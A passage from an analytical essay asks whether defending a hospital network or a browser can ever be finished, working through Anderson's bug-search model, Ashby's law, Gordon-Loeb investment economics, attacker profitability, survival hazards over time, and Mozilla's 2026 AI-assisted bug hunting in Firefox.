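For Brian, *r* is one in a billion and *H* is ten million, so *rH* is 0.01 and the probability is about 1%. In Anderson's textbook version, Brian drafts 50,000 computer science graduates and has 100 million hours a year. The probability is still only 9.5% after one year, but it reaches 63% after ten years, when *rH* is 1. By then Paddy has found about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian knows all ten is 0.63¹⁰, or roughly 1%.

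Brian could set himself a fixed standard, such as a 95% chance of knowing every bug that Paddy finds. If Paddy finds one, Brian needs about 3 billion hours of testing. If Paddy finds ten, he needs about 5.3 billion. The extra testing is needed entirely because Paddy searches longer.

Anderson notes that if only 1% of bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100 people to find one in a year, or has to trade discoveries with other attackers. Even then, the attackers' combined 100,000 hours are only a hundredth of Brian's.

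### When search becomes cheap

Brian loses because ten million hours is a small number next to a billion. AI agents that can read code and test programs cheaply might change that. Suppose Brian completes a year of testing and fixes everything he has found before Paddy starts. (Whether a defender can fix flaws that fast is a separate question.) The number of bugs that Paddy can then expect to find is about

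*N* × *rA* × exp(−*rH*)

where *N* is the original number of bugs and *A* is Paddy's hours. If AI multiplies both men's hours by the same factor, Anderson's figures lead to the following results:

| Hours multiplied by | Brian's hours | Bugs left | Paddy's hours | Bugs Paddy expects to find | Chance he finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 10 | 100 million | 905,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
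| 100 | 1 billion | 368,000 | 100,000 | 37 | Practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 45 | 1 million | 0.045 | 96% |

Easier search helps Paddy at first, because he finds ten times as many bugs while Brian has removed only a tenth of them. Much later it helps Brian, because he has found almost all the bugs. In the last row he would meet the hospital's standard of 95%. So the famous result that one attacker beats a huge team depends on how much both sides search, and a large enough increase on both sides reverses it.

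The reversal depends on every bug being equally hard to find, though. In real programs, testers find some bugs within minutes and might not find others in a century. Once they have removed the easy ones, further testing finds fewer and fewer. Anderson explains in a later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that the failure rate of a large system therefore falls only as *K*/*H*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Researchers first noticed this pattern in the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Engineers who build safety-critical systems express it as a rule of thumb that a program expected to run for a million hours between failures needs at least a million hours of testing.

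Under this rule, an attacker who searches for *A* hours, far fewer than the defender's *H*, can expect to find about *KA*/*H* flaws. If *K* is 1, the defender needs about 20 hours of testing for every hour the attacker spends to have a 95% chance that the attacker finds nothing. The defender therefore needs 20,000 hours against an attacker who spends 1,000, and 20 million against one who spends a million. In its most precise form, the second view is that the hospital's standard sets the ratio of the defender's hours to the attacker's, so the total the defender needs depends on how long the attacker searches.

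Cheaper labour for both sides would then make no difference, because the ratio would stay the same. Anderson similarly concluded that publishing a program's source code, which makes flaws easier to find, helps attackers and defenders equally in the ideal case. AI would change the balance only if it lowered one side's costs more than the other's.

The National Academies experts think AI will favour attackers in the near term. AI can speed up exploring a network, finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) and deceiving staff. A defender's work, such as checking alarms and installing updates without breaking anything, is harder to speed up because several teams often have to coordinate. Over the longer term, the experts think AI could favour defenders. They also warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in this field, which makes the trend hard to track.

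Withers gives a different reason. The most capable AI models may become so expensive to run that a defender cannot afford to use them on the whole network, while an attacker can afford to use them on one part of it. Anderson had already examined a similar argument, that bandits in the Wild West could concentrate on one bank while the sheriff had to guard them all. He pointed out that concentrating helps only if the attacker is better than the defender at choosing where to look. If flaws are scattered at random and both sides choose at random, an hour of work is equally useful on any part of the program. Withers's argument still holds if the expensive models find flaws that no amount of cheaper testing would reveal. An hour of the attacker's work is then worth more than an hour of the defender's, so comparing the hours each side works understates the defender's disadvantage.

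### Ashby's law

A defender might also worry about the number of different attacks it has to answer, however few hours each one takes to find. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, dealt with this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. His law of requisite variety is often shortened to the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. For a defender, it can take the form

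number of outcomes ≥ number of kinds of attack ÷ number of responses

Suppose the hospital faces 16 kinds of attack, and its agent can see which one is under way and choose from four responses: disconnecting a machine, resetting a password, restoring a backup or blocking an address. The agent must use at least one response against four or more kinds of attack, because using each against only three would cover just 12. If a response leads to a different result for each kind of attack, those four attacks produce four different results, so the agent cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 16 ÷ 4 = 4. To guarantee a single outcome, such as "records safe and wards open", it needs 16 responses.

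The law fits the second view well. If attackers invent 16 more kinds of attack, the same four responses leave at least eight outcomes, and an agent that wants only one outcome now needs 32 responses. It has to keep learning responses as long as attackers keep inventing attacks.

But people who apply the inequality to security often leave out its conditions. It counts outcomes but doesn't measure whether they are bad. The four outcomes that remain might be harmless delays of different lengths, all of which a satisficer could accept. It also assumes that the agent can tell the attacks apart. If two attacks look identical in the logs, the agent has to answer both in the same way, so 16 responses may not be enough. More responses therefore help only if detection is good enough.

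Most importantly, the inequality assumes that a response never has the same result against two kinds of attack. Ashby allowed for cases in which it does. If one response can turn up to *k* kinds of attack into the same outcome, the lower limit becomes

number of outcomes ≥ number of kinds of attack ÷ (number of responses × *k*)

With 16 attacks, four responses and *k* equal to 4, the limit is 1, so the law no longer prevents the agent from always reaching the outcome it wants. If *k* is 16, the agent might need only one response.

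### One response to a whole class

The strongest reply to the second view is that good defences have a very large *k*. Many software attacks make a program write data outside the memory meant for it. An attacker might send a 500-character name to a program with space for 100. In an older language such as C, the other 400 characters can overwrite neighbouring data or instructions and let the attacker take control. A memory-safe language prevents this either by blocking the build of any program that might do it or by stopping the program before the write happens. This one defence covers the thousands of places where programmers can make the mistake and the several ways attackers can exploit each one.

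Anderson recognised this in 2001 as one way out of Brian's predicament. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, a common mistake of this kind, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into code a computer can run) might remove all of them. In *System Evaluation and Assurance* he adds that, if 90% of the flaws in a system are stack overflows and a compiler traps them, they count as a single vulnerability in his model. Brian then only has to know what kind of bug Paddy has found, without finding it himself.

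A change of design can do the same. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about how security experts think, uses the example of a file of everyone's passwords. An ordinarily careful engineer imagines ways an intruder might read the file and blocks them one after another, perhaps by moving it to a protected part of the disk. An expert dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a way to check passwords without that assumption. The standard solution is to store only the result of a calculation that is easy to perform on a password and very hard to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. An intruder who reads the file, even by a route nobody has thought of, finds no passwords in it.

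This weakens the second view considerably, because the attacker can keep finding new attacks without creating new work for the defender. A satisficing agent may be able to use this just as well as a maximiser. It can choose a memory-safe program once and stop looking for overflows in it, much as a defender in a safety game can stop planning once it knows which moves to avoid.

How much work remains depends on how many classes of attack there are and how often new ones appear. Anderson wrote in 2008 that it had taken many years to "sort-of-not-quite fix" stack overflows, and that new kinds of vulnerability came along all the time. Many memory-safe languages let programmers switch off the protection for parts of a program, and a program in a safe language may call older code that has none. An intruder who has the file of hashed passwords can hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches,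 so "hospital123" would not stay secret for long. These defences also do not help when a nurse types her password into a convincing copy of the hospital's login page.

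## The view that defence is bounded only for a chosen level of risk and a chosen period

On the third view, an agent may be able to finish the task "keep the expected loss from intrusions at or below $150,000 until 31 December", but it cannot finish the task "keep the hospital secure". Somebody has to choose the amount and the date, because no fact about the network determines them. Economists who study security usually think this way. They treat protection as something a firm buys until more is not worth the price, and they expect some risk to remain.

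On this view, a single gap need not be fatal. If it were, a defender who failed to do everything might as well do nothing. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. With the article's assumed two billion internet users, even two million attackers would have a thousand potential victims each. Most things escape attack because nobody tries, and few of them are impregnable. The article also criticises the usual advice, to protect things in proportion to their value, as too vague for deciding which attacks to ignore.

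### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave a more exact answer. They consider a firm that decides once how much extra to spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Let *L* be the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks, so that the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is

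[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no finite sum reduces it to zero. In their model, a firm should keep spending until another dollar lowers the expected loss by only a dollar.

They work through two classes of breach function. In the first,

*S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

where *α* and *β* describe how productive the spending is. Suppose the hospital is certain to face an attack this year, the attack has a 50% chance of success, and a breach would cost $400,000. With *α* equal to 0.00001 and *β* equal to 1, which are Gordon and Loeb's own figures, the results are as follows:

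| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $33,333 | 37.5% | $150,000 | $183,333 |
| $41,421 | 35.4% | $141,421 | $182,843 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $900,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $920,000 |

The best choice is to spend $41,421, about 21% of the original expected loss, which leaves a 35% chance of a breach. To meet its standard of a 95% chance of no intrusion, the hospital would have to spend $900,000, more than twice what the breach would cost. An agent that limits expected loss may therefore stop at a very different point from one that limits the chance of a breach.

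A satisficer does well in this example if its standard is a sum of money. If it is told to keep the expected loss at or below $150,000, it can stop after spending $33,333, which leaves the hospital only $490 worse off than the best choice would. A maximiser would have to know *α* and *v* quite precisely to gain that $490.

In the second class, *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), and very exposed information is very expensive to protect. With the same *α* and *L*, the firm should spend nothing if *v* is below about 10% or above about 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much.

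For both classes, the best investment is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the first class, the highest possible share is (*β*/(*β* + 1))^(*β* + 1), which is 25% when *β* is 1 and approaches 1/e as *β* grows.

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model maximises its net benefit rather than satisficing. Like Stigler's used-car buyer, it stops because further effort costs money. Its stopping point is therefore only as good as the prices it uses. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the model only partly covers a hospital where an intruder could interfere with drug pumps.

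### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the rule holds for every breach function that meets their conditions. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to many more functions. The rule holds whenever each dollar removes the same or a smaller share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it did.

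The reason takes only a few steps. Let *z*\* be the best investment and *S*\* the chance of success that remains. The last dollar lowers the expected loss *S*\**L* by one dollar, so it removes a share 1/(*S*\**L*) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share. The remaining chance *S*\* is therefore at most *v* × exp(−*z*\*/(*S*\**L*)), which rearranges to

*z*\* ≤ *vL* × *y* × ln(1/*y*), where *y* = *S*\*/*v*

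The quantity *y* × ln(1/*y*) is never greater than 1/e, whatever *y* is.

Some defences break this condition because they remove a growing share of the risk as they near completion. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, studied functions in which a sum *b* eliminates the threat entirely:

*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for *z* below *b*, and 0 from there on

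The best investment can then be as much as ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k* − 1) of the expected loss. This share approaches 50% as *k* falls towards 2. Willemson showed how to adjust the functions to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Without the technical condition that the second derivative be continuous, *k* could fall towards 1 and the share could approach 100%. Hausken had found counterexamples earlier, but his functions departed further from the original model.

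Suppose the hospital can eliminate an expected loss of $200,000 by replacing an old records system for $190,000, with each dollar removing an equal part of the risk. Every dollar spent then prevents about $1.05 of expected loss, so the hospital should pay for the whole replacement, even though the price is 95% of the expected loss. The first view's finished defences, such as a verified kernel, might follow the same pattern. An agent that stopped spending at 37% of the expected loss would leave such a project unfinished.

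The model also assumes that attackers do not react to what the firm spends. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much effort to put in. In that model, a rational defender may want to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and Gordon and Loeb's figure is too low for a broad range of initial vulnerabilities. The 37% rule is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has done enough, although comparing costs and benefits is still valid.

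### Making attacks unprofitable

A hospital could also base its standard on the attacker's costs and gains. A criminal who wants money has no reason to break in if doing so costs more than it would earn, so the agent could stop adding defences once a break-in was unprofitable, even if it was still possible.

That standard is higher than it looks when many hospitals use the same software. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider a thief who finds an unknown flaw and robs one organisation after another until somebody discovers the flaw and the manufacturer fixes it. If all the victims are alike, the flaw is worth

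(*p* × loot − *c* × punishment) / *d*

to the thief, where *p* is the chance that a theft succeeds, *c* the chance that it leads to a conviction, and *d* the chance that it exposes the flaw.

Suppose each hospital holds $50,000 worth of loot, *p* is 80%, *c* is 1%, and the punishment is equivalent to losing $1 million. Each theft then brings $40,000 − $10,000 = $30,000 on average. If *d* is 5%, the thief can expect 20 thefts, so the flaw is worth $600,000. A hospital that considered only its own $50,000 might feel safe once a flaw cost $60,000 to find, but that is only a tenth of what the flaw is worth to the thief.

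By the same formula, if hospitals share what they learn from attacks and *d* doubles to 10%, the value of the flaw falls to $300,000, and software that was too weak before may be strong enough. Schechter and Smith also consider a thief who attacks many victims at once, before anyone can fix the flaw. If each extra victim adds one percentage point to the risk of losing all the loot, the thief does best to stop at about 50 victims.

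Criminals also have to find victims worth robbing. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, this difficulty prevents many technically easy attacks. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Turning access into money is hard as well. The article cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

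None of this deters an attacker who disregards the expense and risk of an attack. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists benefit from the damage itself, even if they steal nothing, and probably think they have less to lose if they are caught. A government that wanted to disable hospitals during a war would be in a similar position. Against such attackers, the hospital has to make a break-in difficult in itself or limit the damage that follows.

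The method also fails if attacks become cheaper. Suppose an attack brings in an average of $100 and costs $150. If the cost falls by more than a third, the attack becomes profitable even though nothing at the hospital has changed. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models make it cheaper to write attacks on rarely used software, and can increase the revenue by helping criminals blackmail individual victims. It adds that models, unlike people, get cheaper over time. A standard based on the attacker's profit therefore needs an end date, and it has to allow for what attacks will cost by then.

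### Preparing for the worst attacker

Since the hospital cannot know who will attack, it might train its agent against the strongest opponent imaginable. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested how this affects a defender that learns from experience. They simulated an attack on a network of 50 computers with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. The attacker enters at a random machine and wins by controlling more than 80% of the network. The defender wins by removing the attacker or by holding out until the time limit.

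The defender sees alerts, some of them false, but does not directly see which machines the attacker controls. It can scan for intrusions, make machines harder to attack, or restore a machine to its original state, which is the most expensive action.

Galinkin and colleagues trained two defenders against attackers that were also learning. The "optimistic" defender faced an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, while the "pessimistic" defender faced one that could see everything the defender could. After 3,000 training games, the researchers tested each defender in 500 games against both kinds of attacker, and against a scripted attacker that neither defender had faced in training.

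The pessimistic defender did worse on average. Restoring machines made up 41.85% of its actions, compared with 33.4% for the optimistic defender, and it spent fewer turns making machines harder to attack. It never chose to do nothing, while the optimistic defender chose to do nothing 1.4% of the time. In a hospital, each unnecessary restoration might take a ward's computer out of use. However, each defender did relatively better against the kind of attacker it had trained against, and both did well against the scripted attacker.

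Planning for the worst case may have done badly partly because of how the pessimistic defender was trained. The defender learned to lose less badly rather than to win, and training it for up to 10,000 games made it worse. A better learning method might have found a strategy that coped with the strongest attacker without overreacting to the others. The experiment does not show how much of the disadvantage would remain with such a method.

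Given the experiment's results, the third view requires a person to specify the attackers as well as the level of risk and the period. An agent that achieves "a 95% chance of no intrusion this year" against ordinary criminals might not achieve it against a foreign intelligence agency, and training it to defend against the agency could make it worse at defending against the criminals.

### What a longer period demands

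The length of the period matters as much as the level of risk. The hazard is the chance that a defence fails in a given year if it has held until then. If the yearly hazard *h* is constant, the chance that the defence survives *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Period | Chance of survival with a 1% hazard | Yearly hazard that gives 95% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 5% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.51% |
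| 100 years | 37% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 0.0051% |

A hospital might aim each January for a 95% chance of getting through the year without an intrusion. If it only just meets that standard each year, it has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without an intrusion, and after 14 years an intrusion is more likely than not.

For unlimited time, any constant hazard leads to certain failure. A defence can still have a positive chance of lasting for ever if its hazard falls quickly enough. For small hazards, 1 − *h* is close to exp(−*h*), so the chance of surviving every year is roughly

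exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + …))

The chance of surviving for ever is above zero if and only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite sum, assuming no single year is certain to bring failure. A hazard that starts at 2.5% and halves every year adds up to 5%, which gives about a 95% chance of surviving for ever. A hazard of 2.5% divided by the year number also falls towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

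"Zero" can mislead here, because the second defence still has a 70% chance of lasting a million years. The hospital should care about the difference only if it needs protection for ever. For any ordinary deadline, the size of the hazard up to that date matters more than what happens in the limit.

The effort needed to keep lowering the hazard depends on whether improvements last. Suppose, as before, that one round of work halves the hazard. If the effect is permanent, one round a year is enough to halve it every year. If the effect wears off at the end of each year, the agent needs ten rounds in the tenth year and a hundred in the hundredth to achieve the same decline.

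Real protection is somewhere in between. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that protection loses a fixed share of its value each year as technology ages. If the hospital's protection is worth $1 million and loses 20% a year, the hospital has to spend $200,000 a year to maintain that value. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) adds that a new technology could also lower the best level of spending, so a plan for several years should leave room for spending to change.

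Callegaro and colleagues set a planning period with a fixed end, but the agent can't just spread its budget evenly over it, because attacks come in bursts. In their model, each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. In one simulation, each attack directly triggers 0.6 more on average, and those trigger others, which raises the attack rate from a background of 27 per unit of time to a long-run average of 67.5. They found that a defender who responds to bursts does considerably better than one who follows a fixed plan.

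Defending something that can be copied takes much less effort. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) showed in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that data can have a positive chance of surviving for ever if the number of independent copies grows only logarithmically with time. Suppose each copy of the hospital's records has a 10% chance of destruction each year, and the hospital quickly replaces any copy it loses. It starts with three copies and adds a fourth in year 5, a fifth in year 25, a sixth in year 125, and so on. The chance of losing every copy in the same year adds up to about 0.4% over the first four years, 0.2% over the next 20 and 0.1% over the next 100. It keeps halving with each later period, so the total is 0.8% and the records have a better than 99% chance of surviving for ever.

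Even this is not a task in Yudkowsky's sense, because the agent can never stop replacing lost copies. But the work in any one year is modest, which may be enough for the hospital.

The copies also have to fail independently, and an attacker will try to make them fail together. If an intruder with one administrator's password can delete every copy, adding copies does not reduce that risk. If the chance of this happening is 1% a year, the records have at most a 37% chance of lasting a century, however many copies exist. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice, and note that a large collection of backups may itself attract terrorists.

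Many things also have no copies. The hospital can keep many copies of its records, but it can't copy a patient on a drug pump. Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to last, being many and being smart. Natural selection relies on numbers, while an individual or a civilisation has to rely on intelligence.

### Losses that can be repaired

So far, a single failure has ended the defence. For many services, it only interrupts them, and the usual measure is then availability, the share of time a system works:

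availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose attackers bring down the hospital's appointment system after an average of 730 days of normal running, and the agent needs ten days to restore it. The system's availability is 730/740, or 98.6%. If better backups cut the repair to one day, availability rises to 730/731, or 99.86%. Preventing nine out of ten attacks would have the same effect.

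The system will almost certainly fail many times in a century, but its availability can stay at 99.86% throughout. The hazard does not have to fall towards zero, so the agent can meet the same standard every year with roughly the same work, as long as failures don't become more frequent or harder to repair.

Stolen records are different because the hospital cannot make them secret again, so the repair time after the first theft is in effect infinite. A patient's death is also irreversible. For such losses, the relevant measure is the chance that the event never happens during the period, which shrinks as the period gets longer.

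The same attack can cause both kinds of loss. If criminals encrypt the hospital's records, the agent can restore them from a separate backup. Schechter and Smith recommend frequent, secure backups for this reason. But if the criminals copied the records first, they can still threaten to publish them. An agent judged only on availability might restore everything within an hour and count that as success.

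An average also doesn't show when the failures happen. An availability of 99.86% allows about 12 hours of downtime a year, which is a nuisance if it stops appointments but may be fatal if it stops intensive care. It makes sense for the hospital to set an availability target for the office computers and a much stricter limit on the chance of even one intrusion into the pumps.

### Who sets the limit

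Hospital managers are the obvious people to choose these limits, but they do not bear all the losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* separates an organisation's own losses from the losses a breach causes others. Suppose a breach in the earlier example costs the hospital $400,000 and its patients another $1.6 million. With the same breach function, counting both losses raises the best investment from $41,421 to about $216,000, which lowers the chance of a breach from 35% to 16%. An agent that correctly followed the managers' figures would stop far too early from the patients' point of view.

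This has happened in practice. *Economics of Information Security* describes hospital records systems that had comprehensive billing features for the administrators who specified them but protected patients' privacy less well. In Britain and the Netherlands, poor regulation let banks pass the cost of cash-machine fraud on to their customers, so the banks had too little reason to prevent it. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), counting other people's losses in a later version of the Gordon-Loeb model adds at most 37% of those expected losses to the best investment. That limit presumably depends on the same kind of assumptions as the original rule.

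A defender also needs a threshold for acting on alarms. Galinkin and colleagues describe a defender that acts once it thinks the probability of an intruder is high enough, with a threshold that is either based on the network's value and the cost of acting or supplied by someone. Suppose an intruder is present 1% of the time and sets off an alert 10% of the time, and false alerts occur 2% of the time whether or not an intruder is present. After one alert, the probability of an intruder is about 6%. An agent that restored machines at every alert would usually do so when there was no intruder, but one that waited for near certainty might act too late.

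Attackers can benefit from knowing a defender's threshold. Galinkin and colleagues show that an attacker who can see the threshold should stop just before crossing it and demand a ransom for the machines already taken. This is a weakness of defending to a fixed standard, and the hospital would benefit from keeping its threshold secret.

The chosen level of risk may also be unattainable. Gordon and Loeb consider a variation of their model in which part of the risk remains however much a firm spends. If that part is an 8% chance of a breach, the firm cannot meet a standard of a 95% chance of avoiding one. Unlike a satisficer with an unattainable standard, the firm would still know when to stop, because another dollar of spending would eventually reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar.

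In other cases, nobody can tell whether the agent has met the limit. To show from experience alone that the yearly hazard is below 0.05%, the hospital would need about 6,000 years without a breach, or one year without a breach at 6,000 equally well-defended hospitals. By then, attackers might have changed their methods.

In either case, the agent should keep its standard fixed, carry out the best plan it can in its 400 hours, report the remaining risk, and leave the decision to a person. That person could give it more hours, delete old records that nobody needs, or take the most sensitive systems off the network. If they do none of these, the hospital has to accept the 8% risk.

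## Whether the supply of weaknesses runs out

If the hospital's browser has exactly 100 flaws, a defender who finds and repairs all of them has finished, no matter how long attackers keep searching. If flaws keep turning up, the amount of work the defender has to do depends on how hard attackers look. The first two views therefore differ partly on a factual question, whether searching eventually uses up the flaws.

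### A hundred flaws

An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out when discussing how AI affects organisations with outdated defences. The paper credits Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) with examining what happens in cybersecurity when both sides invest more. A similar small model shows why the outcome can change as investment grows.

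Suppose a program has *N* flaws and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it, which has probability *p*, and the defender misses it, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected number of useful flaws is therefore

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With 100 flaws, the results are as follows:

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender missed | Chance the attacker has none to use |
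|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 0.008% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 0.008% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.95% | 99.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

When both sides get better at searching, the attacker benefits until each side finds half the flaws, and after that the defender benefits. Anderson's comparison of Paddy and Brian had a similar turning point, although Paddy searched far less than Brian.

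The attacker and defender may not be equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability *a* and the defender with probability *d*, the attacker can expect *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) useful flaws. Even an attacker who finds every flaw can expect only *N* × (1 − *d*). A defender who finds 99.95% of 100 flaws leaves an average of 0.05, which meets the hospital's 95% standard even against an attacker with unlimited time. If defenders could find that large a share, the second view would be wrong about this program, because more effort by the attacker would no longer create more work for the defender.

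The model makes several assumptions:

- The number of flaws is fixed. Nobody adds code, and no repair creates a new flaw.
- Every flaw is equally hard to find.
- The two searches are independent, so a flaw that the attacker has found is no more likely than any other to be one the defender has found.
- The defender repairs everything it finds, and every user has the repairs, before the attacker strikes.
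- One flaw is enough for an attack.

Differences in difficulty matter most once the defender has found most of the flaws. Suppose each side has a 99% chance of finding each of 90 flaws and a 50% chance of finding each of the other ten. The attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender missed in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so the ten hard flaws make up nearly three quarters of the total. That total, 3.4, is lower than the 5.6 that the formula gives for the same average chance of discovery, because the defender has probably fixed the flaws that are easiest for the attacker to find. But the defender can't reduce it much by getting better at finding easy flaws.

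The attacker's and defender's discoveries may overlap more or less than the independence assumption implies. If both sides give the same AI model the same instructions, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever runs it first benefits. If the attacker deliberately looks where the defender doesn't, more of the attacker's discoveries will be useful.

The last assumption is too pessimistic for a browser. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. Suppose the 100 flaws are split evenly between the two kinds and *p* is 99%. The chance that the attacker has at least one of each kind is about 15%, compared with 63% if any single flaw were enough.

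A satisficing defender also has to know when it has found enough flaws. A scan that finds nothing might mean that no flaws are left or that the scanner cannot recognise those that remain. Reports from outsiders can help distinguish the two. If independent researchers report 40 flaws and the defender had already found 36 of them, the defender probably finds around 90% of flaws. This estimate works only if the outsiders search differently from the defender, because if both tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate will be too high.

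### Mozilla's argument

Firefox offers an unusually public test of the model. In February 2026, Mozilla began intensively searching the browser's code with the most advanced AI models, including some from Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) adds that 14 of them were high-severity. Mozilla then searched with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found in that search.

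Mozilla had never expected to eliminate every way to attack its browser. It tried to make attacks so expensive that only governments and others with enormous budgets could afford them. Automated tools missed flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months of expert work on one flaw and be fairly sure no tool had already exposed it.

Mozilla thinks AI removes this advantage. Its engineers had found no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. They also hadn't seen a flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The second observation matters because fixing the familiar flaws would not be enough if later models could discover stranger ones that nobody understands today. Mozilla doubts that this will happen, because people designed Firefox's modules so that others could reason about them, which limits how obscure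 its flaws can be. It therefore concludes that the number of defects is finite and that defenders will soon be able to find every one.

The first half of that conclusion is almost certainly true, because a program of fixed length can contain only so many mistakes. The second half requires *p* to be close to 1, and the evidence for that is weaker. A model might find examples of every category and still miss many flaws in each. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) acknowledged that the search had not yet found every flaw. The team was still directing the AI mainly to particular files and functions. The AI had found one flaw that was 15 years old and another that was 20, both of which many years of human and automatic searching had missed.

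Mozilla concedes a further risk in a footnote to the April article. As AI writes more software, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Mozilla's argument that flaws are comprehensible would then no longer apply. Mozilla therefore wants critical software such as browsers to remain understandable to people.

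The May article also contains a better example of something finished. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the browser to freeze these templates by default instead of repairing each escape. This blocked a whole line of attack without anyone having to count the flaws that allowed it. When Mozilla's engineers later read the logs of the AI search, they found many failed attempts by the models to escape this way.

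### Firefox after April

If the supply is running out, an equally thorough search should find fewer flaws each month. Mozilla charted the security bugs it fixed each month up to April 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison lists the values. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 bugs a month in 2025, for a total of 258. It then fixed 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

The 423 consisted of the 271 from Mythos Preview, 41 that outsiders reported and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla says it found roughly a third of those 111 also with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third by other methods.

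Mozilla does not seem to have published comparable monthly totals since then, but figures for individual releases give some indication.

| Firefox release | Date in 2026 | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| All April releases | April | 423 |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 |
| 160 | 10 November | More than 100 |
| 161 | 24 November | 110 |

The figures for the last two releases come from two 2026 articles on the Japanese news site Mynavi News, *「Firefox 160」を試す* and *「Firefox 161」を試す*. The count for Firefox 159 comes from Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*, which also reports that Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks since September.

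Mozilla has also changed how it lists flaws. It used to group many internally discovered memory errors under one catalogue number but now publishes each one separately (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). This makes recent lists look much longer than older ones, but Mozilla's total for April already counted every bug inside a group, so the new lists are probably more comparable with that total than the old lists were. By this rough comparison, the two main November releases contained at least 210 fixes, about half of April's total and ten times the monthly average for 2025.

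The fall by half could reflect a shrinking supply of flaws or less searching. The total might still be high because many flaws remain, or because newer models are better at finding them. Nobody held the search constant, so the totals can't show whether the supply is running out.

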